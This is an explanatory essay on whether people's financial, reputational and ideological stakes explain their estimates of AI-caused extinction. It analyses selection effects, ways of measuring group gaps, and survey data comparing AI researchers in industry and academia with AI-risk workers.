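# Do estimates of AI catastrophe follow the stakes of the people who give them?

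## What would show that risk estimates follow stakes?

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe outcome. Over the past decade, researchers have collected these estimates from AI scientists, people who work on AI risk, employees of AI companies, skilled forecasters and the general public. The estimates range from far below 1% to above 50%. Many respondents have a stake in the question, meaning something they gain or lose depending on which view of AI risk prevails, which may be money, a career, a reputation or standing in a community of belief.

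It is hard to test whether people's stakes explain their estimates of AI risk, because gaps between groups are easy to find and several quite different things can produce them.

### Choosing between interested experts

Consider a reader with no training in machine learning who hears one expert call AI catastrophe likely and another call it a fantasy. She cannot check the technical claims herself. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that might help her:

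1. the arguments that each expert gives, for one view and against the other;
2. agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
3. appraisals of the two by people able to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the interests and biases of each expert on the question;
5. the past track record of each.

Goldman did not claim that his list was complete, and most of it works badly for AI catastrophe. The arguments rest on premises that a novice cannot assess, although Goldman thinks she can learn something by watching which side keeps answering the other's objections. The number of experts who agree matters only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If a second expert would be just as likely to follow the first whether the claim were true or false, the second expert's agreement adds no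 evidence. A close-knit community of a thousand worried people, or a thousand dismissive ones, may therefore hold only a few independent opinions. Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide, since a claim that only specialists can judge today can become one that anybody can check later, as with a predicted eclipse. But nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction or use the result.

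So interests and biases matter more here than they would in a dispute between two structural engineers. Goldman claims only that a novice is justified in trusting one expert over a rival if she has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and nothing else to go on. He supports this with a study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

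The rule doesn't help when both experts have something to gain. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, or when she cannot tell which ones are, and suggests that this is the usual situation. It is certainly the situation with AI. Goldman thought a bias shared across a whole field was more serious than an individual's financial interest, partly because outsiders have such trouble seeing it. A shared bias also undermines the second and third items on his list, since the colleagues who agree and those who grant credentials may all have it.

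### Which way does a stake push?

Financial stakes are the easiest to see. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), recounts that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Stakes can also be reputational. One commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on a web forum for effective altruists, argued that an AI safety researcher's job security and status depend on the risk being high. Other stakes are ideological. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and parts of it treat AI catastrophe as a leading priority, so a member who concluded that the danger was negligible might lose standing among friends. One person can have all of these stakes at once, and they can conflict.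 Kokotajlo spoke even though his equity gave him a reason to keep quiet.

It is hard to predict whether a stake in AI would raise or lower someone's risk estimate. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) gives reason to expect an engineer with stock options in an AI company to play danger down: someone whose career, funding and wealth depend on unobstructed development will find it very hard to accept that the product may be unsafe and may need outside regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) gives reasons for a company to play danger up. Talk of extinction makes the technology look powerful, wins executives influence over regulators, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It also lets a company call for regulation of some future machine while its present products escape regulation.

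By the autumn of 2026, this second account had become a common accusation. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accused AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, said the industry itself had imposed the extinction story. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for its Mythos model, though he has a stake in that accusation too, as the head of its competitor OpenAI.

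Another commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed out that explaining risk estimates by people's stakes is too easy to vary. One can claim that safety workers inflate the risk to protect their jobs, that developers downplay it to protect their profits, and that developers who say they are worried are advertising. Because the explanation fits every possible result, no result supports it. To test it, a researcher has to name the stake and say whether it should raise or lower estimates before looking at the answers.

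In reply to the marketing story, Alexander points out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was already discussing in 2013 the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. This is good evidence that a company stake did not create his belief, but the stake could now be sustaining it or making it weaker than it would otherwise be. Alexander also argues that experts without company ties are just as concerned as those with them, which surveys can test.

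The claim that people exaggerate AI risk as marketing is mostly about public statements. An engineer who fills in a confidential questionnaire isn't promoting anything. If exaggeration is strategic, it should shrink in such a survey, whereas a sincere belief biased by years of self-interest would appear there just as strongly. Goldman similarly distinguishes lying from subtler distortions that leave an expert honest but wrong.

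### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose a survey finds that people at risk organisations give higher estimates than other AI researchers. If their stake has biased their judgement, a person's estimate should rise after they acquire the stake and gradually fall after they lose it. People with more to lose should give higher estimates than colleagues with less to lose, and the gap between the surveyed groups should be wider on questions related to the stake than on other questions. Experiments that assign stakes at random would be the cleanest test, though researchers can't assign careers at random.

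The gap may instead come from selection, where people with certain beliefs are more likely to join a group or answer a survey. If so, the difference should exist before anyone joins, and it should not grow with years of membership. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* draws a parallel with philosophy, where most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but it would be misleading to cite them as evidence that most philosophers are. Selection could even explain Goldman's cancer figures, since a drug company may mainly pay for studies of drugs it already has reason to think will work.

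A third possibility is that one group knows more. Then the gap should shrink when researchers compare people who are equally familiar with the subject, or when the two groups share what they know. The better-informed group should also be more accurate on related questions that have since been settled. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That fits the knowledge explanation, but it fits selection about as well, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

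Finally, the two groups may be answering different questions. One respondent may count a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe, while another counts only the death of everyone. If so, the gap between the groups should narrow when researchers fix a definition and an end date, and it should shift when they change the wording. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* noted that in a public survey attached to a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for it in a different way. Respondents' stakes and knowledge had not changed nearly enough to explain that drop.

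These explanations can all be true at once. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, describes the leaders of AI companies as selected for being bullish and eager to raise money, but also as the people who see the most of the next generation of systems. A reader who discounts their forecasts because of selection and fundraising also loses what they know about those systems.

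The shape of the answers doesn't reliably distinguish the explanations either. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tried this with public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, gave a median date eighteen years earlier than other AI researchers, and about 85% of them were more optimistic than the other group's median. Grace reasoned that over-optimism about one's own project would shift the whole curve of predictions proportionally towards the present. Selection would make the AGI curve look like the early part of the general AI curve, with fewer late dates. Expertise might leave a gap at dates that experts would rule out, or narrow the range of predictions. All of these roughly fitted the data, and she concluded that she could not infer much. A single round of answers will probably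 never be enough. Most of the patterns that would separate the explanations require asking the same people at two dates, measuring how much each has at stake, or deliberately changing the question.

### A gap without any bias

Selection deserves a worked example, because its effects are larger than intuition suggests. Imagine 1,000 honest people who have thought about AI. Half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%. Some then go to work for organisations that try to reduce the risk: 4 of the 500 doubters and 40 of the 500 worriers. The average estimate among the 44 members is

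(4 × 2% + 40 × 20%) / 44 = 18.4%

and among the 956 people who stayed out it is

(496 × 2% + 460 × 20%) / 956 = 10.7%.

The members' estimates are still more than seven percentage points higher, even though nobody has slanted an answer, changed their mind or learned anything that the others do not know.

Selection distorts the small group's average much more than everyone else's. The average for the full 1,000 is 11%; the members' average is 7.4 points higher, and everyone else's is only 0.3 points lower. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same point about predicted dates for human-level AI, since far fewer people chose the field than stayed outside it. Selection can also remove worried people from the larger group. A commenter in the forum discussion observed that any forecaster who took the risk seriously might already have left forecasting to work on it. With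 these numbers, this barely changes the larger group's average, but it would matter if a large part of the worried half had left.

If membership biases judgement, the estimates of the four doubters who joined should gradually rise from 2%, while those of the doubters who stayed out should not. None of this shows whether 2% or 20% is closer to the truth.

### Three measures of a gap

The simplest measure is the difference in medians, where the median is the middle answer when all answers are sorted. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) used it to compare experts with the public in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a repeated survey about AI progress. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median for the public was 10%. Survey researchers like medians because a few extreme answers barely change them, but medians can make the gap between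 two groups look larger or smaller than it is. In the example above, the median member says 20% and the median outsider says 2%, a tenfold gap, even though 460 of the 956 outsiders agree with the typical member.

The opposite failure, in which the median hides a minority's high estimates, is more worrying for a subject like extinction. Suppose that everyone in one group of 100 people says 1%, while in another group of 100, 80 people say 1% and 20 say 50%. Both medians are 1%, because the median is the middle answer, however far away the others are. The averages are 1% and 10.8%. A reader who saw only the medians would conclude that the groups agreed, and would miss the 20 people whose answer would justify drastic action if they were right.

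Overlap addresses this by comparing whole distributions. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, define the overlap of groups A and B as

η = ∫ min{f_A(x), f_B(x)} dx

where f_A and f_B describe how each group's answers spread over the possible values x. At each value one takes the lower of the two curves, then adds up the area beneath. The result is 1 if the distributions coincide and 0 if they share nothing. For the 44 members and 956 outsiders it is 0.57, and for the two groups of 100 with identical medians it is 0.80. In simulations, Perugini and colleagues found that overlap correlated only moderately (0.43 to 0.58) with measures built on the difference in means, since it also registers differences in spread and skew. It was less dependable when the two populations really were the same, so a slightly imperfect overlap in a small sample means little.

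A related statistic is how often a random member of one group gives a higher answer than a random member of the other. Murphy and colleagues found that a random expert was 16% more likely than chance to forecast faster progress than a random member of the public. The difference is real, but in many pairs the member of the public still expected faster progress.

The third measure is the share of total variance that lies between groups. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it splits exactly into two parts:

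total variance = Σ (n_g / N) s_g² + Σ (n_g / N) (m_g − m)²

Here n_g is the number of people in group g, N the number overall, m_g and s_g² the group's mean and variance, and m the overall mean. The first sum measures disagreement within groups, and the second measures the distance between group averages. Dividing the second sum by the total variance gives the share accounted for by group membership. In the example the total is 81 and the second sum is 2.5, so membership accounts for 3% of the variance and disagreement within groups accounts for the rest, even though the group medians differ tenfold.

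That 3% depends on who is in the sample. If the sample had included 44 members and only 44 outsiders, with the same mix of views, the share would have been 22%. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in their experts' forecasts to the uncertainty each expert expressed and 51% to disagreement between experts. Any effect of occupation would have to be part of that 51%.

Variance in percentage points also obscures large relative differences between very small estimates. Answers of 0.001% and 0.1% count as almost identical, although one is a hundred times the other. On a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, they are as far apart as 1% and 100%.

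## Do AI researchers in industry and academia give different estimates?

An AI researcher's most obvious stake is their employer, so if money pushes estimates down, researchers in industry should give lower ones than academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the median researcher in each group put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. This counts against a very large financial bias among ordinary researchers, but a moderate one could easily exist, because medians of round numbers can hide modest differences and because "industry" includes any company whose staff publish on AI.

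The figures come from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it sent its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to researchers who had published in leading venues. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon, but the group does not appear to have published them by December 2026. The latest published answers therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

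### The people and the questions

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at any of five large AI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found 18,459 working email addresses. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a small initial trial in which the team offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people, or 15% of those contacted, answered at least one question. The 2022 round had drawn 738 people, or 17%.

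Two kinds of question are relevant to catastrophe, and nearly all respondents saw the one about long-run outcomes. Respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

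Later, each person received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The basic version was about how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second added "within the next 100 years". The third had the same outcome but gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

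| Question | End date | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

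The means are well above the medians because many respondents gave high estimates. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

The medians in the last row are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the likelier of the two. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median five percentage points higher, twice that of the other group. They were assigned that version at random, so the wording probably made the difference, perhaps because a named cause is easier to picture. Working for a company, by comparison, did not change the median.

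### Equal medians

Here are the medians that Grace and colleagues report for different groups of respondents. Region refers to where respondents studied as undergraduates, and the last column combines the three versions of the extinction question.

| Group | Extremely good outcome | Extremely bad outcome | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 12.75% | 5% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 5% | 5% |
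| Asia | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| North America | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Had thought more about the subject | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Had thought less about it | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were a little more hopeful than academics about the best outcomes and no less worried about the worst. Their median probability for outcomes that are good on balance was 30%, compared with 25% among academics. A financial stake could explain the extra optimism, but so could more optimistic researchers choosing to work in industry. Under either explanation, the exact size of the gap isn't safe to rely on.

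A median of 12.75% is presumably the average of two middle answers, such as 12.5% and 13%. Many respondents answered 10% or 15% and few answered in between, so a handful of different respondents could have moved the median to either figure.

Two groups can also have the same median even when their answers differ considerably. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 42% of all respondents answered below 5%, 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%, and 38% answered 10% or more. Most of the middle 20% presumably answered exactly 5%, since people like round numbers. If 49% of industry researchers had answered below 5% and 31% had answered 10% or more, and these percentages were reversed for academics, both medians would still be 5%. Yet academics would be 18 percentage points more likely to see a risk of at least 10%. Nothing suggests that the answers really split this way, but Grace and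 colleagues give only medians for the comparison, which could not reveal such a split.

In the table, people who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, against 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. But the Asian and North American groups both gave a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, and the Asian group was more hopeful about extremely good ones. Since the gap between these two groups appears on one question but not on a closely related one, it may have more to do with how people read the questions than with how worried they are.

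Prior thought may be a result of concern as much as a cause of it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Two tables in their paper are also inconsistent on how prior thought relates to the estimates. In the table of percentages, 41% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 68% of those who had thought little. In the table of medians, those who had thought more gave it a higher chance, 15% compared with 10%. A group's median cannot be 15% if only 41% of its members answered above 10%. The figures for extremely bad outcomes are inconsistent too, since 71% of the group that had thought a lot is reported to have answered above 10%, yet its median is listed as 5%.

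The preprint and the journal article have the same numbers, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce the error. Swapping the two columns of percentages would reconcile the figures for good outcomes but not those for bad ones. The 71% looks especially doubtful because, together with the corresponding 34% for people who had thought little, it would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more. That would leave only about 30 among the other 970 people. It is best to ignore both tables on this point until somebody recounts the answers. The error doesn't affect the extinction medians of 9% and 5%, which come from a separate question.

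Seniority is a better measure than employer of how much a researcher has invested in the field. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share was 54.4% among people with five or more years in their field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with twenty or more. A reputational stake could explain this decline, since someone who has spent two decades on AI has more to lose if the public comes to see it as dangerous. The decline could also arise because senior researchers have seen earlier promises fail, or because worried people have left for other work. Grace and colleagues regard the effect of seniority as small, and it is small compared with the disagreement among people of equal seniority.

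### What "industry" covers

Financial stakes in AI vary widely among people who work in industry. The industry respondents may include an engineer at OpenAI with millions of dollars in stock, a researcher at a carmaker and someone who detects fraud for a bank. Strict rules on the most capable models would hurt the engineer and might not affect the fraud specialist at all. AI Impacts did not ask respondents about equity, pay or plans to change jobs.

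Suppose a tenth of the industry respondents worked at frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models, and their equity made them 20 percentage points less likely than their industry peers to put the risk at 5% or more. The share of all industry respondents who put it that high would fall by two percentage points, and the median estimate would almost certainly not change.

If academics share part of industry researchers' financial stake, comparing the two groups will understate its effect. Professors consult for technology companies and accept grants from them, and many doctoral students hope to work for one. Academics may also have a stake of their own, because grants and attention go to problems the public thinks are urgent.

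### The missing industry researchers

Industry researchers were less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and made their best guess at each person's employer. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the biggest imbalance they found.

How much could this distort the overall results? The answer depends on how many respondents worked in industry. Take 20% as an illustration. Industry researchers would then make up

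20% / 0.61 = 33%

of the people who did not respond, and

(0.15 × 20%) + (0.85 × 33%) = 31%

of everyone invited. A survey with the right mix would give industry 31% of the weight instead of 20%, so any overall share would change by

(0.31 − 0.20) × (industry share − academic share) = 0.11 × the difference between the groups.

If 50% of industry researchers and 60% of academics put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, the overall share would be 58% with the survey's actual mix of the two groups and about 57% with a representative mix. For the share under a representative mix to fall to half, industry researchers would have to be about 70 percentage points less likely than academics to answer 5% or more, which would mean that almost none of them did. But their median answer was 5%, so at least half of them answered 5% or more.

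So the shortage of industry researchers did not produce the headline figure. But this correction assumes that, in both industry and academia, researchers who ignored the invitation think like those who accepted it. Because 85% of the people contacted did not reply, a fairly small difference of opinion between them and the respondents would matter much more than the mix of employers. If 58% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have done so, most of the researchers contacted would put it below 5%.

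### Wording, funders and absent sceptics

Some researchers chose not to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He especially objected to being told to assume high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher expects, and argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

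Dietterich is right about the assumption that such machines will exist, but it can't explain the 5%, because the three extinction questions don't tell anyone to make it. Their medians are 5%, 5% and 10%. It also isn't obvious whether the problem van Erven complains about would raise or lower estimates, since the one version that named a mechanism drew the highest. A broader form of Dietterich's objection is harder to dismiss. All of these questions mention extinction, and a respondent who had never considered it may conclude that a sensible person would give it some probability. Researchers who find the premise absurd may also leave the survey, as Dietterich did, in which case the wording affects who is counted.

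Other critics worry about the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both support work on catastrophic risks from AI, and Scientific American describes Open Philanthropy as a promoter of effective altruism. Grace replies that such work has been easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone in particular. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing response bias and then introduce some on purpose.

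That seems a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate slanting. Funding could still have a subtler influence, because people who care about extinction fund surveys that ask about it. Any such influence would affect industry researchers and academics alike, though, so it might raise both medians but would not easily hide a gap between them.

The most serious worry is still that researchers who are unconcerned about AI did not reply. In January 2024, a commenter on Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace's *FAQ* contains several replies, some stronger than others.

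People invited to the survey could not easily tell what they were declining, because the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It did link to earlier rounds and name some of the team, so a curious recipient could have found out what the survey covered. Grace also tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, including Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which has long warned of extinction from AI) and none at all. Every combination of logos drew replies from 8% or 9% of people before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. A logo could also have attracted worried researchers and put off a similar number of sceptics, which would change the mix of opinions without changing the response rate.

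About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Another 492 opened it and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, including them would lower the share of people answering 5% or more from 58% to 49%.

Committed worriers seem too few to have driven the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them answered 5% or more, 53% of the other respondents must have done so too. Grace's best evidence is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among people who could not remember thinking about the subject or had only discussed it a few times. Such people probably did not take the survey because AI risk alarmed them.

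But if someone who has barely considered a question gives the same answer as everyone else, the answer may depend more on how the question was asked than on any settled belief. Asking for a percentage instead of odds can itself raise estimates of very small risks. Including such people also weakens the comparison between industry and academia, because a financial stake has had little chance to bias someone who is thinking about the subject for the first time.

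Survey estimates can depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The organisers adapted the question from AI Impacts, but they changed its wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space and asked it more than two years later. AI Impacts' respondents were also clearly much less self-selected than this audience.

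In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 authors from two of the same conferences about the same five long-run outcomes. Grace and colleagues cite that survey's median for the extremely bad outcome as 2%, while AI Impacts' own surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 all produced 5%. Wording may explain the difference, since AI Impacts notes that the 2019 team had reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Whatever the cause, the gap between these teams' results, from much the same population, is larger than any gap associated with employer.

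### A survey that asked about worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject the practice of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this practice treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In the summer of 2024, they sent their own survey to 99,516 authors of AI papers, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. The first results appeared in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), published by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation.

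O'Donovan and colleagues put their survey's response rate at 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both are correct, because about 7,600 people (7.6% of those invited) started the survey, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 (4.3%). AI Impacts had higher rates on both measures, with 18% opening its survey and 15% answering something. Grace also points out that O'Donovan and colleagues report no attempt to measure how people who replied differed from those who didn't, though the team accepts that some self-selection is likely.

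O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for a probability. They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, and 3.4% fell under existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggested they were not.

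O'Donovan and colleagues did not measure how likely respondents thought extinction was, and their findings about researchers' priorities mostly agree with those of the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey appear to have felt this way. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern various problems deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem on the list.

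The 3.4% also depends on which answers count as being about catastrophe. A further 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will pursue what people want and remain under their direction. Another 1.0% were about humans losing their agency, which could count as a catastrophe under AI Impacts' wording. Together, the three groups make up at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could belong to several categories. That is still a minority, but it would be close to the share about misinformation.

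Comparing researchers by employer is more useful for the question of stakes than the dispute over the 3%. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we would expect if financial stakes influenced their views. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% of others). This doesn't fit well with the idea that people in the industry talk AI up for commercial reasons, at least when they are answering a questionnaire.

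O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their text or images, a rule that could cost those companies a great deal. Among academics, 47% said yes, as did 43% of industry researchers, and the difference was not statistically significant. If employment strongly biased researchers towards their employers' interests, one would expect a clear difference on this question. But, as before, most of the industry respondents may have worked for companies with little to lose.

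Beliefs about the technology divided researchers more sharply. About half of the sample agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed, which supports Dietterich's point that many researchers do not take it for granted. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to say AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

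## Do people who work on AI risk give higher estimates than other AI experts?

People who work on reducing AI risk have given higher estimates than other AI researchers in every survey that allows a rough comparison, but the size of the gap is far less certain. Their median has ranged from two to six times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, depending on who ran the survey and how they worded the question.

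People who work on AI risk have a professional stake in the danger being real. But even without that stake, they would give higher estimates than other AI experts, since most of them presumably took their jobs because they were already worried.

### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Forty-four people (38%) replied.

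Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20% and the mean 30%. When he asked about the same outcome happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean 40%.

Both figures cover more than extinction. A pleasant future that fell far short of what was possible might count, and one respondent said their number would be lower if only outright disasters counted. Respondents also disagreed widely. One put both probabilities at about 2%, and another put both above 95%.

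On the question about AI systems' failures, respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave much higher estimates than those who named another employer. The five from MIRI gave a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, compared with a mean of 28% and a median of 26% among the 22 others. Respondents from OpenAI gave a mean of 21% and also a median of 26%, so there is no clear sign that working for a company lowered their estimates.

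Only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI staff, though Bensinger had invited 17 people from there. But even if the other 12 had all given 28%, the average from elsewhere, MIRI's average would be 43%. Leaving out the five lowers the overall mean only from 40% to 35%, although some of the 17 respondents who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI. MIRI is the organization most publicly committed to the view that AI is likely to be disastrous, so its staff would be the most embarrassed if the danger were small. It also attracts people who already hold that view. One staff member has argued that pessimism did not bring the institute more money or a more enjoyable social life.

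In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastic loss from unsolved safety problems above 10%. In the 2021 survey, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so on the closest question. If the field punishes people for giving low numbers, that does not reliably stop them from doing so, at least in a survey.

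Another team had surveyed much the same community nine months earlier. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers replied in August 2020. A member of the team later reported that the respondents' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

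If anything, those estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse of AI. The mix of people may explain part of the difference, since only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI. The form of the question may explain more. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents filled in a blank, and many of them knew that he thought the risk was high.

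The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The lowest of these was 5%, which was also the median among AI researchers in 2023. But the question was not limited to AI, and one attendee was thinking mainly of events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

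| Respondents | Replies | Outcome | End date | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | 44 | Drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what was intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
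| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |

The 2020 survey of risk workers gives the fairest comparison with AI researchers, because its outcome is the closest to the one the researchers estimated. The risk workers' median in that survey is double the researchers', but their mean is only about 40% higher. The risk workers' medians in the 2020 and 2021 surveys differ by 20 percentage points, which is more than the gap between risk workers and researchers.

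It also isn't clear whether concern for reputation would raise or lower a risk worker's estimate. A low number might disappoint colleagues, while a high one can make them sound like a crank to everyone else. One respondent to a 2020 survey of the field recalled feeling odd about answering 65% when reputable effective altruists would probably say 10%.

The summit's organisers also asked where money should go, and the answers don't look like simple self-interest. Attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of up to three fields that most needed extra resources. But many attendees do not do technical research, and they may work in the fields they favoured, such as policy and advocacy.

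### Field's comparison

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field put the same questions to safety researchers and other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of the people emailed had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of ERA, a Cambridge programme in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample were ERA fellows, and ERA funded the study, which Field carried out while a fellow there.

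Field's respondents rated nine statements, six of which are shown here, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite its title, the paper reports no probabilities of catastrophe from them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
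| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

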